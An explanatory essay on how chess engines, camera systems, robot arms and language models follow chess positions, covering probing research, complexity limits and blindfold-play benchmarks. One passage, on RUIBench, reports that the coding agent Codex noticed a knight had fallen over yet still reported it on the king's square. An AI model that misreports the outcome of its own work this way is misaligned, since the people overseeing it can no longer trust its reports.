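Stefan Meyer-Kahlen and Rudolf Huber designed UCI, the standard way for a chess engine to communicate with the program that draws the board. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* specifies that all communication uses plain text commands. After 1. e4 e5, the display program sends the line "position startpos moves e2e4 e7e5". The engine sets up the starting position on its internal board, plays the two moves and waits for the command to start searching for a move.

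Stockfish works this way too, according to its help text. *stockfish cli*, a web page about using the engine without a graphical display, shows a session in which the user types the move e2e4, gives Stockfish one second to calculate, and gets the reply c7c5. To continue the game, the user has to send the whole list of moves again with the new one at the end.

An engine therefore gets the same information as a blindfold player, a list of moves in notation, whether or not there is a board on the screen. Switching off the monitor would not change its calculations or its chance of winning.

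Bunthut's comment on Expertium's post is therefore correct for engines, but for an uninteresting reason. Removing the visible board deprives a person of something useful, but it doesn't affect an engine, which keeps its own board in memory. To handicap an engine comparably, someone would have to stop it from storing a position at all, and then it couldn't play.

The nearest equivalent to showing an engine the board is sending it the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which UCI also allows. FEN describes the pieces, the side to move, the rights and the counters in one line of text. An engine that receives a FEN line doesn't have to replay the game, but after 40 moves by each side this saves only 80 updates, which is very little work compared with the search that follows. FEN also leaves out the earlier positions, so the engine can't detect whether the current one has occurred before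 and has slightly less information than a "blindfold" engine that receives the full list of moves.

### What if the engine had to look at a real board?

Seeing a physical chessboard is a separate job that needs a camera and its own program. That program has to find the board, work out which way round it is, and identify every piece from an angle at which tall pieces hide short ones.

Govind and Arandjelović (2026), in *Chess Position Recognition using Faster R-CNN*, tested a system on 342 computer-generated pictures of positions from real games. It got 99.57% of the squares right, but with 64 squares on each board, only 76.61% of the boards were completely correct, and 96.49% had at most one mistake. The system often mistook the head of a bishop, king or queen for an extra pawn. An older program called Chesscog got 93.86% of boards completely right on pictures from the same collection, but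 its users had to tell it which way round the board was.

These were easy pictures, all of the same chess set from similar angles. Real photographs are more varied. *End-to-End Chess Recognition* (2023) introduced *ChessReD*, a collection of 10,800 smartphone pictures, but its system read only 15% of the test boards correctly. Abeykoon, Kasundra and colleagues (2025) raised this to 64% in *CVChess*, though their figure leaves out about a sixth of the photographs, in which their program couldn't find the board. They then photographed a different chess set with another phone, and the program produced a full position for only 133 of 445 pictures.

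Training on artificial images may help a program read chessboards in photographs. tchauffi's *ChessSight detector v0.2.0* describes a program trained without any real photographs that read the board exactly in 71.24% of 306 pictures from *ChessReD*.

Even a perfectly read photograph would give the engine less information than the moves do. As Govind and Arandjelović point out, a single picture generally doesn't show whose turn it is or which castling and en passant rights remain. A system that films the whole game can infer these, and it can recognize each position more easily because only 30 or 40 can follow from the last one. But the text interface makes all this work unnecessary, so relying on sight makes chess harder for an engine, even though seeing the board makes it easier for people.

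### Moving the pieces

In New York, two grandmasters moved the pieces for Carlsen. An engine needs the same help unless it controls a robot.

*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes training a cheap 3D-printed arm to move one king on an otherwise empty board. The arm was controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as to move the king from e4 to a5, into arm movements. A trial succeeded if the king ended upright with its centre inside the right square.

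The best version succeeded in 18 of 25 trials. It was trained on 10,000 simulated moves and then on 128 moves that a person made by guiding the arm. Without the simulated training, the same 128 examples led to only 2 successes. The king's base is 20 millimetres wide, and a grip a few millimetres off centre knocks it over. The arm bends by up to two centimetres under load.

At a success rate of 18 in 25, the arm would complete ten moves in a row only about 4% of the time. An ordinary game also has other pieces in the way. Kripner and Straka built a system that plays full games on the same arm, but they present it only as a demonstration and did not measure its reliability. Their results show how hard it is to train a general-purpose model on cheap hardware, and a more precise arm might do much better.

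A capable language model doesn't solve the problem either. In one simulation from *RUIBench* (2026), a test of ways for AI agents to control robots, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to capture a king with a knight. The knight ended up on its side near the edge of the board, and the robot arm disturbed two pawns. Codex noted that the knight had fallen over but still reported that it was on the king's square. When the same model was given only the images, without the history of its attempt, it identified the failure.

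## What must a language model do to follow a game from its moves alone?

A language model has no built-in board, so it has to work out the position from the moves. It can do this inside the network while calculating the next move, or write the position out as text and then read it.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Language models work on text divided into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues made each square name one token, so the move e2e4 becomes "e2" and "e4". Their network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It turns each token into a list of 768 numbers and passes the lists through 12 layers, each of which recalculates every list. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token's list take in information from the lists for earlier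 tokens. After the last layer, the network converts the most recent token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

To find out what stands on f3, a transformer can use attention to find the last move that ended there, say g1f3, and then check for an earlier move to g1. If there isn't one, the piece is the knight that started the game on g1. But if the piece has moved ten times, this method requires tracing all ten moves.

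A transformer has a limited number of steps to work out the position, because information only moves up through its layers. At move 21, layer 5 can use what layer 4 produced at move 20, but not what layer 12 produced. The transformer therefore has to assemble each new position from earlier moves and partial results within its fixed number of layers, whereas a chess engine updates the finished position from the previous move.

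### Where can the bishop go?

In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained their network only on lists of moves. In the test with the bishop on f1, they gave the network "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1" and took its next token as the bishop's destination.

White's pawn has left e2, so the diagonal from f1 to a6 is open, but the pawn on g2 blocks the other diagonal.

| Predicted square | What the answer suggests |
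|---|---|
| b5 | Legal, and the move that the player actually made |
| e2, d3, c4 or a6 | Also legal, because the pawn is no longer on e2 |
| g2 | The right direction for a bishop, but the network has missed the pawn |
| g1 | An empty square, since the knight has left, but a bishop can't move sideways |

One correct answer is weak evidence that a network is following the game, because bishops often go from f1 to b5 or c4 early on, and a network could learn this pattern without keeping track of the moves. The actual tests therefore used sequences of 51 to 100 moves, counting White's and Black's separately, that did not occur in the training games.

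The network named a legal square 74.0% of the time after training on 15,000 games, 92.9% after 50,000, and 97.7% after 200,000. But when the researchers asked about a piece other than the one the player had moved, the network trained on 200,000 games named a legal square only 91.9% of the time. The rules apply equally to both pieces, but the other piece often has no sensible move, and the network had learned from games in which people try to make sensible moves, so some of its success came from familiarity with human play.

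A second test separated finding a piece from moving it. Toshniwal and colleagues added occasional piece letters to the training games, so that they could end a list of moves with "N" and see whether the network named a square with a knight on it. In the example, f3 and b1 are both correct. After training on 200,000 games, the network named a correct square every time when given the kind of piece that moved next in the game, and 99.6% of the time when given another kind. Many of its illegal moves probably had causes other than failing to locate a piece, such as another piece in the way.

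The network also did better when it could attend to the whole game. Limiting attention to the last 50 tokens, or about 25 moves, lowered the share of legal answers from 97.7% to 95.8%. The drop was larger with 50,000 training games, from 92.9% to 86.0%.

### Finding a board inside the network

Legal moves are only indirect evidence that a network has computed the position. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) looked for the position directly in the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games in standard notation. The models processed the games one character at a time and were given no explicit information about the board.

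Karvonen then trained a linear probe for each square, a classifier that multiplies each of a layer's 512 numbers by a weight and adds up the results to choose among the square's 13 possible contents. A linear probe is too simple to replay a game, so if it gives the right answer, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to work out what is on the square.

The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in games outside their training data, which is about one wrong square in every four boards. Probes on an untrained network got 74.7% right, which shows how accurate they can be by predicting what each square usually contains. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of the smaller network and layer 12 of the larger one, so the networks computed the position gradually over several layers.

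A probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. Karvonen tested this by finding a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracting the probe's pattern for that pawn from the activations, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the network used the internal board, it should then play as if the pawn were gone. The edit raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. The edit sometimes also blurred the network's representation of other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

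### Good directions from a bad map

Even a network that makes legal predictions and has a readable internal state may not have learned the rules coherently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an imagined game to show why legal predictions are weak evidence that a network has learned the rules. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until the board is full. A program that keeps no record of the game and picks a column at random will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full.

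In their main experiment, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in Manhattan. Almost every turn the models predicted was possible, and probes could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. (In chess, this would mean comparing 1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Nc3 with 1. Nc3 Nf6 2. Nf3, which lead to the same position.) The network trained on random routes passed for only about half the places tested, and those trained on shortest routes did much worse. The street map that best fitted the random-route network's directions contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist.

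The bad map led to errors when the network had to leave its chosen route. The network trained on the shortest routes normally gave valid directions 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other valid turns, only about two-thirds of its routes were valid.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, ran a test on 24 chess transformers similar to that of Vafa and colleagues, who did not test chess. An opponent playing White chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. The models trained on the largest collections of games made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests, but all of them made illegal moves against this opponent. One trained on 16 million human games did so in just under 40% of its games. When the games began with 60 random legal moves, the figure rose to 86%.

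Balogh and Jelasity also found that the boards their probes recovered had little to do with the moves most of the networks chose. This may not contradict Karvonen's results, because they used different notation and probed only the last layer, whereas Karvonen found the clearest board well before it. By the last layer, a network may already have used the board to choose a move. Karvonen's intervention is good evidence that his networks used an internal board, but it doesn't show that every chess transformer does, or that the board is always right.

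### What a fixed number of layers can do

These experiments concern particular networks. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) asked what any transformer with a fixed number of layers could do, however well trained.

The argument starts with a shuffling problem. Five balls stand in a row, and someone reads out a list of swaps: 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The task is to say where ball 5 ends up. The order of the swaps matters, so counting them isn't enough.

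Merrill and colleagues show that chess contains this problem. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Black can then swap the pieces on a8 and c8 in six moves: a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8 and a6a8. Between these moves, White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar sequences swap the other pairs. The notation gives only the squares, and a queen can make any move that a rook can, so the moves do not reveal which piece is the rook. To find the rook after thousands of swaps, a player has to solve the shuffling problem.

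Standard notation would show which piece moved, since Ra7 is a rook move and Qa7 is a queen move. Merrill and colleagues note that tracking the state may be easier in that notation, and their result covers only moves written as pairs of squares.

The rest of the argument uses two classes of problems from the theory of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. In both classes, the number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square or cube.

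- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Their gates can check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve if the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Their gates take at most two inputs.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. The argument then runs as follows:

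1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, and with ordinary limits on the precision of its numbers, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this in an earlier paper.
2. The shuffling problem is among the hardest in NC¹, as David Barrington proved in 1989. If it were in TC⁰, the two classes would be the same.
3. Following chess moves written as pairs of squares is at least as hard as the shuffling problem.
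4. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow every chess game of every length.

Most researchers believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still describes the kind of lower bound that a proof would need as a central open problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers noticed a more recent, AI-written argument in a paper that OpenAI published in November 2026. It argues that circuits need slightly more than a linear number of gates to detect duplicates in a list. Independent specialists have yet to verify the argument, and even if it is correct, it wouldn't separate TC⁰ from NC¹. That would require a much stronger kind of result, showing that some problem in NC¹ can't be solved by any circuit with a fixed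 number of layers and a polynomial number of gates.

Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on a version of the shuffling problem. The transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. A recurrent network, which updates a stored summary after each item, needed only one layer at every length they tried. But the transformers also needed more layers for longer sequences in an easier problem that is in TC⁰, so a network may fail to learn a method even when the theory doesn't rule it out.

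### Games of ordinary length

The theorem concerns a single network that must be right about every game, however long. It does not determine whether a transformer can follow a 40-move game or how often a network will be wrong about typical games.

A moderate number of layers might be enough to follow a long game if the network combined moves in pairs. For example, e2e4 and e4e5 combine into one instruction: whatever stood on e2 is now on e5, and e2 and e4 are empty. The network could then combine the pairs, and so on, doubling the number of moves covered in each round. A game with 40 moves by each side would take 7 rounds, enough for 2⁷ = 128 moves, and 12 rounds would cover 4,096. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the length of the game, but it has no upper limit, so a fixed number of layers would eventually be too few. Castling, promotion and en passant would complicate the method,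 and trained networks may not work this way.

Merrill and colleagues also leave out the rules for draws. Their shuffling sequences repeat positions far more often than a real game would. If players always claimed the draws the rules allow, no game could go on forever, and a large enough network could in principle cover every possible game.

### Writing the position down

A model can also avoid the limit by writing out intermediate steps. Whatever it writes becomes part of its input, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer as text. The model could write the position after the first move, use it to write the position after the second, and continue to the end of the game. Each step is a small change to a known position, and the number of steps grows with the length of the game. The theorem does not apply here because it concerns a single pass through a fixed number of layers.

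Reasoning models, language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, can follow a game by writing out the position after each move. A position in FEN, the one-line notation that chess engines accept, is about 50 or 60 characters long, so doing this for 80 moves takes over 4,000 characters. The model also has to copy every unchanged square correctly each time, or the mistake will carry over into later positions.

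Writing down only the final position doesn't help in the same way, because the network still has to work it out from the moves. In 2023 this was too hard for many language models. *ChessGPT* (2023) reports a test in which models had to turn a list of moves into a FEN line. The two comparison models scored below 10% for similarity to the correct line, while models trained on chess data did much better.

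### Chess-World-Model

Walker and Lyons's *Chess-World-Model*, which appeared in May 2026 and has since been revised, is the most detailed test of how well networks can work out positions internally. It contains 10 million human games from the website Lichess. After every move, a network has to give all 75 labels that describe the state. An answer counts as exact only if every label is right, including the move counters.

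During training, these networks received the correct state after every move, whereas Karvonen's network learned only to predict the next character. They are therefore not language models in the strict sense, and the test measures what a design can learn when it is taught the state directly.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A recurrent network keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it after each move, much like the rule Sᵢ = δ(Sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). Merrill and colleagues proved that an earlier version of Mamba shares the transformer's theoretical limit because its updates are too simple. Walker and Lyons chose designs with richer updates and built each in four sizes, with 1, 2, 4 and 6 layers.

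All the networks learned only from human games, but they were tested on three sets of 10,000 games. The first contained new human games, which averaged about 69 moves, counting each side's moves separately. For the second, a program picked legal moves at random until each game ended, which took about 328 moves on average. The third contained random games cut to the same lengths as the human ones.

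The table shows the percentage of positions each network got exactly right. Sizes are approximate and in millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Test games | Size | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 26.69 | 41.23 | 51.97 | 49.47 |
| Human | 8 | 74.44 | 96.57 | 98.13 | 99.12 |
| Human | 18 | 99.86 | 99.85 | 99.94 | 99.93 |
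| Human | 40 | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.99 | 99.96 |
| Random, human lengths | 3 | 12.38 | 19.44 | 26.47 | 23.68 |
| Random, human lengths | 8 | 39.10 | 74.65 | 81.62 | 88.43 |
| Random, human lengths | 18 | 92.51 | 94.40 | 97.52 | 98.06 |
| Random, human lengths | 40 | 97.38 | 96.60 | 99.03 | 98.71 |
| Random, full length | 3 | 2.63 | 4.14 | 5.66 | 5.05 |
| Random, full length | 8 | 8.58 | 33.16 | 33.31 | 36.15 |
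| Random, full length | 18 | 59.45 | 70.85 | 68.78 | 56.88 |
| Random, full length | 40 | 72.93 | 73.46 | 81.13 | 61.19 |

The transformer was far behind at the two smaller sizes. This fits the theory, since it had only one or two layers to work out the position. At the largest size, it beat SLiCE on the shortened random games. But Walker and Lyons made the networks wider as well as deeper, so the results don't show how much the extra layers helped.

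Richer updates usually helped the recurrent networks. On the shortened random games, Mamba-3 scored between 3 and 13 percentage points higher than Mamba-2, depending on size, although it had slightly more parameters. Gated DeltaNet allowed a fairer comparison, because Walker and Lyons could restrict its updates without changing its size. The version with richer updates scored 8 points higher at 8 million parameters but had no advantage at the largest size.

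Every design eventually failed in the full-length random games. The largest Mamba-3 network got all 75 labels right for about 89% of positions between moves 160 and 180, 46% between moves 320 and 340, and none between moves 500 and 520. Even in that last group, it got about 73 labels right per position on average.

Some of these errors were in the move counters. Across all full-length random games, the largest Gated DeltaNet network placed every piece correctly in 87% of positions but got both counters right in only 66%. Human games seldom last hundreds of moves, so the networks had little practice with high move numbers. The low scores on long games therefore exaggerate how often the networks lost track of the pieces.

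### What random games reveal

The shortened random games give a better picture of what the networks had learned. They follow the same rules as the human games and have the same lengths. Their moves are also familiar, since all 1,968 combinations of squares and promotions in them occur in the training games. The main difference is that their positions look unlike those people usually reach.

At 8 million parameters, the transformer got 74% of positions from human games right but only 39% of those from random games. A network that applied the rules equally well to any position would show no such gap, just as a chess engine shows none. The transformer must have relied partly on shortcuts, regularities that hold in most human games but that the rules don't guarantee. For instance, a network might learn that e1g1 means White has castled. This is usually true in human games, but in a random game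 the piece on e1 could easily be a rook or a queen.

These shortcuts also work in new games, as long as people played them, so they are not simply memorized games. About 17% of the move sequences in the human test, counting the opening moves up to each stage of every game, also occurred in the training data. When Walker and Lyons left these out, the largest networks were still right about at least 99.93% of positions.

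Larger networks relied less on shortcuts but didn't close the gap in accuracy between human and random games. The largest Mamba-3 network made a mistake in roughly 1 in 10,000 human positions and 1 in 100 random ones. It followed 99.8% of the human games from start to finish without an error, compared with 89.4% of the shortened random games, so a test on human games alone would have made it look almost perfect.

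The evidence is mixed on whether training on random games helps a network follow a game. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on artificial games of Othello had a much more coherent internal state than one trained on championship games. But in chess, Balogh and Jelasity found that an ordinary next-token network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against their most effective opponent.

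## How well do language models play chess without a board?

Small transformers trained only on chess can make legal moves more than 99% of the time when given just the previous moves, at least in ordinary games. General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn chess from the games in their training text and do worse. In a 2025 test, the best of them, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, gave a legal move in 87% of positions, and the others did so in 44% to 79%. By June 2026, several systems could play a whole game to checkmate without a board, though the evidence is four games that one developer selected.

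Many chess tests for language models give the model the board, so they aren't blindfold. The board usually comes as text, either a FEN line or a grid of symbols, and none of the tests described here used pictures. Some tests also supply a list of legal moves, which reveals much of the position. If the list includes f1e2, f1d3, f1c4, f1b5 and f1a6, there must be a bishop or queen on f1 with nothing blocking its way to a6.

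A language model given only the moves has to work out the position, but it doesn't have to remember the game, because the moves stay in the conversation, where it can look back at them. The players in Beijing didn't have this advantage, because FIDE didn't let them write their moves down.

### Taking the board away

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with and without a board. In three of its four modes, the model receives the position as a FEN line: Bullet, which forbids written reasoning; Blitz, which allows it; and Standard, which is meant for reasoning models. In the fourth mode, Blindfold, the model sees only a conversation in which its moves alternate with the opponent's, and it may reason in writing before it answers.

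The models played over 800 games. Liu and colleagues also asked models for a single move in each of 1,000 positions from such games, using the same positions in every mode. The table shows the percentage of these moves that were legal. The figures with the board shown come from Standard for the reasoning models and from Blitz for the others.

| Model | Reasoning model | Board shown | Moves only | Moves plus a list of legal moves |
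|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | yes | 98.0 | 86.9 | 98.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking (ByteDance) | yes | 90.7 | 43.6 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | yes | 85.5 | 68.7 | 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | yes | 82.5 | 44.6 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | no | 71.6 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | no | 68.4 | 77.3 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | no | 64.2 | 75.3 | 96.1 |
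| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | no | 63.7 | 66.0 | 96.5 |

All four reasoning models did worse without the board. o3 lost 11 percentage points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 38, and Doubao lost 47. The other four models did no worse, and two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3, did clearly better.

These positions were hard to follow. They came 47 turns into a game on average, or about 94 moves counting both sides, whereas the human games in Walker and Lyons's test averaged about 69. They also came from games between language models, which often play strangely, so many probably looked unlike anything in human chess.

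### Rebuilding the position or guessing

Liu and colleagues read some of the answers and concluded that the reasoning models tried to rebuild the position from the moves and often failed. GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 mostly carried on from the last move in the conversation, which the researchers call laziness. In one game, GPT-4.1 had just moved a bishop to h3 and answered "h3e6" with no analysis. Given the same game, Doubao began listing White's knight moves and got stuck repeating the moves between f7 and h8.

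This kind of guessing can produce many legal moves, because moving the same piece again requires only information about what that piece is and what stands in its way. But the moves should be worse, and GPT-4.1's were. With the board provided, 29.3% of its answers were among Stockfish's top three moves. Without the board, 20.2% were, although about as many of its moves were legal.

A model that rebuilds the position should also fail more often in long games, because it has more updates to get right. DeepSeek-R1's legal answers came after an average of 72 moves (apparently counting both sides' moves) and its failures after 112. For o3, the averages were 88 and 129. For GPT-4.1, both were 94, as one would expect from a model that wasn't tracking the whole game.

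Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a less clear case. Liu and colleagues believe that it did reconstruct the board, without writing much down. Yet its averages, 92 and 94, differed about as little as GPT-4.1's. In the game with the bishop on h3, Claude worked out only part of the position, which was enough to choose a move. It knew that White had a rook or a queen on e7, but not which, and chose e7a7, which either piece could play.

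Another, simpler reason some models lost nothing is that they made poor use of the board when they had it. GPT-4.1 could read a FEN line well enough to name the piece on a given square 98% of the time, but it still chose an illegal move, or gave no usable one, in more than a quarter of positions. In a separate run with the board shown, adding the game's earlier moves in standard notation raised its legal-move rate from 68.4% to 75.4%. GPT-4.1 may have been trained on more lists of moves than FEN lines, since such lists are common in its likely training text.

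Liu and colleagues asked the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao to write out the position as a FEN line in 100 of the blindfold games. DeepSeek-R1 got 5% exactly right and Doubao 1%. These scores understate how well the models followed the pieces. A FEN line ends with the move number, which many of the answers got wrong, so a model could place every piece correctly and still fail.

Some of the failures may also have had more to do with the token limit than with chess ability. The reasoning models were limited to 16,384 tokens per answer, and a model that keeps repeating the same reasoning, as Doubao did, can use them all before choosing a move. A model that reasoned in a more organized way might do much better without knowing any more about chess.

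### From one move to a whole game

A legal-move rate of 98% sounds nearly perfect, but a game takes many moves. If each move is legal with probability p, regardless of what happened before, the chance that n moves in a row are all legal is pⁿ. Over 40 moves, o3's two rates give

- with the board: 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45, or a bit less than half of all games;
- without it: 0.869⁴⁰ ≈ 0.004, or about 1 game in 275.

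To finish 99 out of 100 such games without an illegal move, a model would need to play legal moves about 99.975% of the time, or make no more than one illegal move in 4,000.

This calculation wrongly assumes that mistakes are independent. In blindfold play, they become more common as the game goes on. The average test position in ChessArena came 47 turns into a game, later than any move of a 40-move game, so o3's rate over such a game should be better than 86.9%.

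Mistakes also cluster, so the number of games a model will finish can't be predicted from its average rate of legal moves alone. A model that has put a rook on the wrong square may try to move it from there several times in one game, then make no mistakes in another. Suppose o3 played half its games perfectly and made legal moves only 73.8% of the time in the other half. Its average would still be 86.9%, but about half of its 40-move games would contain no illegal move, rather than 1 in 275.

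When models can see the board, the effect of game length can reverse. Across all of ChessArena's games, most of which showed the board, illegal moves fell from 5.4% of attempts in the first 40 moves to 1.4% between moves 120 and 160. Endgames have fewer pieces, so there are fewer ways to make a mistake.

o3 did better in the real blindfold games than the calculation suggests. It won all 16 games it played without a list of legal moves. Only 2.1% of its attempts were illegal moves, and another 7.4% were in a format that the system couldn't read. ChessArena allows five retries before a player forfeits, so occasional errors didn't make o3 forfeit.

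But these wins show little about whether o3 could last a whole game. It won 15 of the 16 because its opponent ran out of retries, and the games lasted only 19 moves on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet forfeited 14 of the 28 games it played under the same conditions. In 2025, a blindfold game between language models usually ended when one of them could no longer find a legal move.

### Four games to checkmate

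The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, contains the best evidence that language models have since improved. Fugu is a language model that passes each request to one of several stronger models and returns the answer. These models include Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Each game began with a fixed opening, which the players received as a list of moves in UCI notation. After that, each message contained only the opponent's latest move. The players had no diagram, FEN line, list of legal moves or outside tools. Sakana AI prints four games, all of which Fugu won by checkmate. Three were against Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Sakana AI calls Models A, B and C without revealing which is which. The fourth was against Stockfish 18, limited to about 2100 Elo.

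| Opponent | Fugu's colour | Moves Fugu made without a board | Game ended at move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Black | 28 | 33 |
| Model B | Black | 18 | 26 |
| Model C | Black | 16 | 25 |
| Stockfish, about 2100 | White | 20 | 28 |

Fugu made 82 moves from memory of the conversation, and its three language-model opponents made another 60. Fugu checkmated all three. If a player had an 86.9% chance of making a legal move each turn, which was o3's rate in 2025, its chance of making 82 legal moves in a row would be about 1 in 100,000.

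Fugu also played well. According to Sakana AI's analysis, its moves were on average about 0.18 to 0.30 pawns worse than the engine's best choice, while its opponents' moves were 0.46 to 0.72 pawns worse. The analysis found no mistakes or blunders by Fugu in any of the games, although the engine's search was fairly shallow, at eight half-moves.

Sakana AI says that it chose these games as illustrations and that they don't represent a win rate. Without knowing how many games Fugu played, nobody can work out how often it loses track of the position. A printed game record also contains only legal moves, so it wouldn't show an illegal move that a player tried and then corrected.

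The win over Stockfish doesn't show that Fugu plays at a 2100 level either. By the Elo formula, a 1700 player would score about one point in every 11 games against a 2100 player, so a much weaker player could win once given enough games.

The games were also fairly short. The longest ended after 66 moves counting both sides, while DeepSeek-R1's failures in ChessArena came after 112 moves on average and o3's after 129. Fugu might fail in the same way in a long endgame.

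Finally, Fugu is a system that uses several models. It can send one move to GPT-5.5 and the next to Claude, so the models it beat probably chose some of its moves. Each would have had to reconstruct the position from the conversation. The games show what a system built from the leading models of mid-2026 could do when it played well, but not which of those models was responsible for the results.

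### Illegal moves with the board in view

Language models make illegal moves even when they are given the whole position, so an illegal move doesn't prove that a model has lost track of the pieces. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested models on 1,000 puzzles, each with a text description of the board. GPT-4o solved half of them and gave illegal moves in 12.7%, while Claude 3 Opus gave illegal moves in 46.4%. Neither model had a game to follow, so they must have misread the board, misapplied the rules or made a mistake in writing the answer.

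For this reason, a low legal-move rate in a blindfold test doesn't by itself measure state tracking. The drop in that rate from a test with the board shown to a blindfold test is more informative, as long as the model can use the board when it has it. The drop from 98.0% to 86.9% for o3 is good evidence of a tracking problem. GPT-4.1's rate stays at about 72% in both tests, which gives almost no evidence about its tracking.

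*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models in a set-up nearly the reverse of blindfold chess. On each turn, the model could ask for a diagram of the current board and a list of legal moves, but it never saw the earlier moves. Most models couldn't consistently beat a program that picked legal moves at random. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and non-reasoning models won 0.7%. Non-reasoning models lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly giving an invalid reply.

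Kolasani and colleagues then changed the set-up for two reasoning models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both at low reasoning effort. The scores below are percentages, with a draw counting as half a win.

| What the model gets | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up: it must ask for the board and the legal moves | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| The board and the legal moves in every prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
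| The board as a FEN line instead of a diagram | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| The earlier moves as well | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |

o4-mini's score ranged from 73.3% to 96.7%, although the chess was the same in every row. Replacing a diagram of chess symbols with a FEN line, which most people would find harder to read, improved its score by more than 20 points. Each figure is based on only 30 games, so differences of about 10 points could be chance. The larger differences are hard to attribute to chance, so a single score for "chess with a board" depends heavily on how the researchers present the board.

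Ratings from different pools of players aren't comparable, according to the notes on the *LLM Chess* leaderboard. In ChessArena, o3 had a rating of 1948 with the board shown, which would make it a strong club player. Kolasani and colleagues rated o3, at low reasoning effort, at about 758. Much of the gap comes from the different rating scales. ChessArena rates its random player at 1524, higher than several language models, because so many of the models forfeit.

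Maia-1100, a program built to play like an amateur and rated about 1600 on the website Lichess, is a better point of comparison. It won all 44 of its games in ChessArena, including those against o3.

*Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, tests only how well a model chooses a move. Each of its 100 puzzles is a position written as a FEN line, with one best move. Epoch AI generated the positions from games that began with six random moves by each side, so the positions can't have been in the models' training data. In December 2025, every leading model solved less than 40% of the puzzles. Five human players rated between 1700 and 2400 each tried about 20 puzzles, spending a few minutes per puzzle, and solved between 40% and 75%.

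An outside audit in October 2026 found that even on this test, several versions of Claude had often used up their tokens without giving an answer. Epoch AI released a second version of the test that month. It gives a model up to a million tokens per puzzle, prompts it to continue if its answer breaks off, and asks for an immediate move if the tokens run out. Epoch AI describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old ones, so running out of tokens can't have been the main reason for the low scores.

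### Do people never make illegal moves?

*ChessBench* (2026) summarizes results from a website that ranks language models at chess. Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote the summary in July 2026. Its figures are second-hand and need confirming, and it is unclear from the summary whether the models could see the board.

The site's "coherence" score is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 ranks first with 0.915, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.890, while o3 scores 0.716. Neither share can exceed 1, so GPT-5.4 played at least 91.5% of its games without an illegal move. If the figures are right, the best models of early 2026 were well ahead of o3 but still made illegal moves in some games.

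By contrast, according to the summary, anyone who has learned the rules, child or adult, would score about 1.0, and no competent human makes such moves. That may be roughly true of experienced players who are looking at a board and have time to think, but the summary includes no records to support it.

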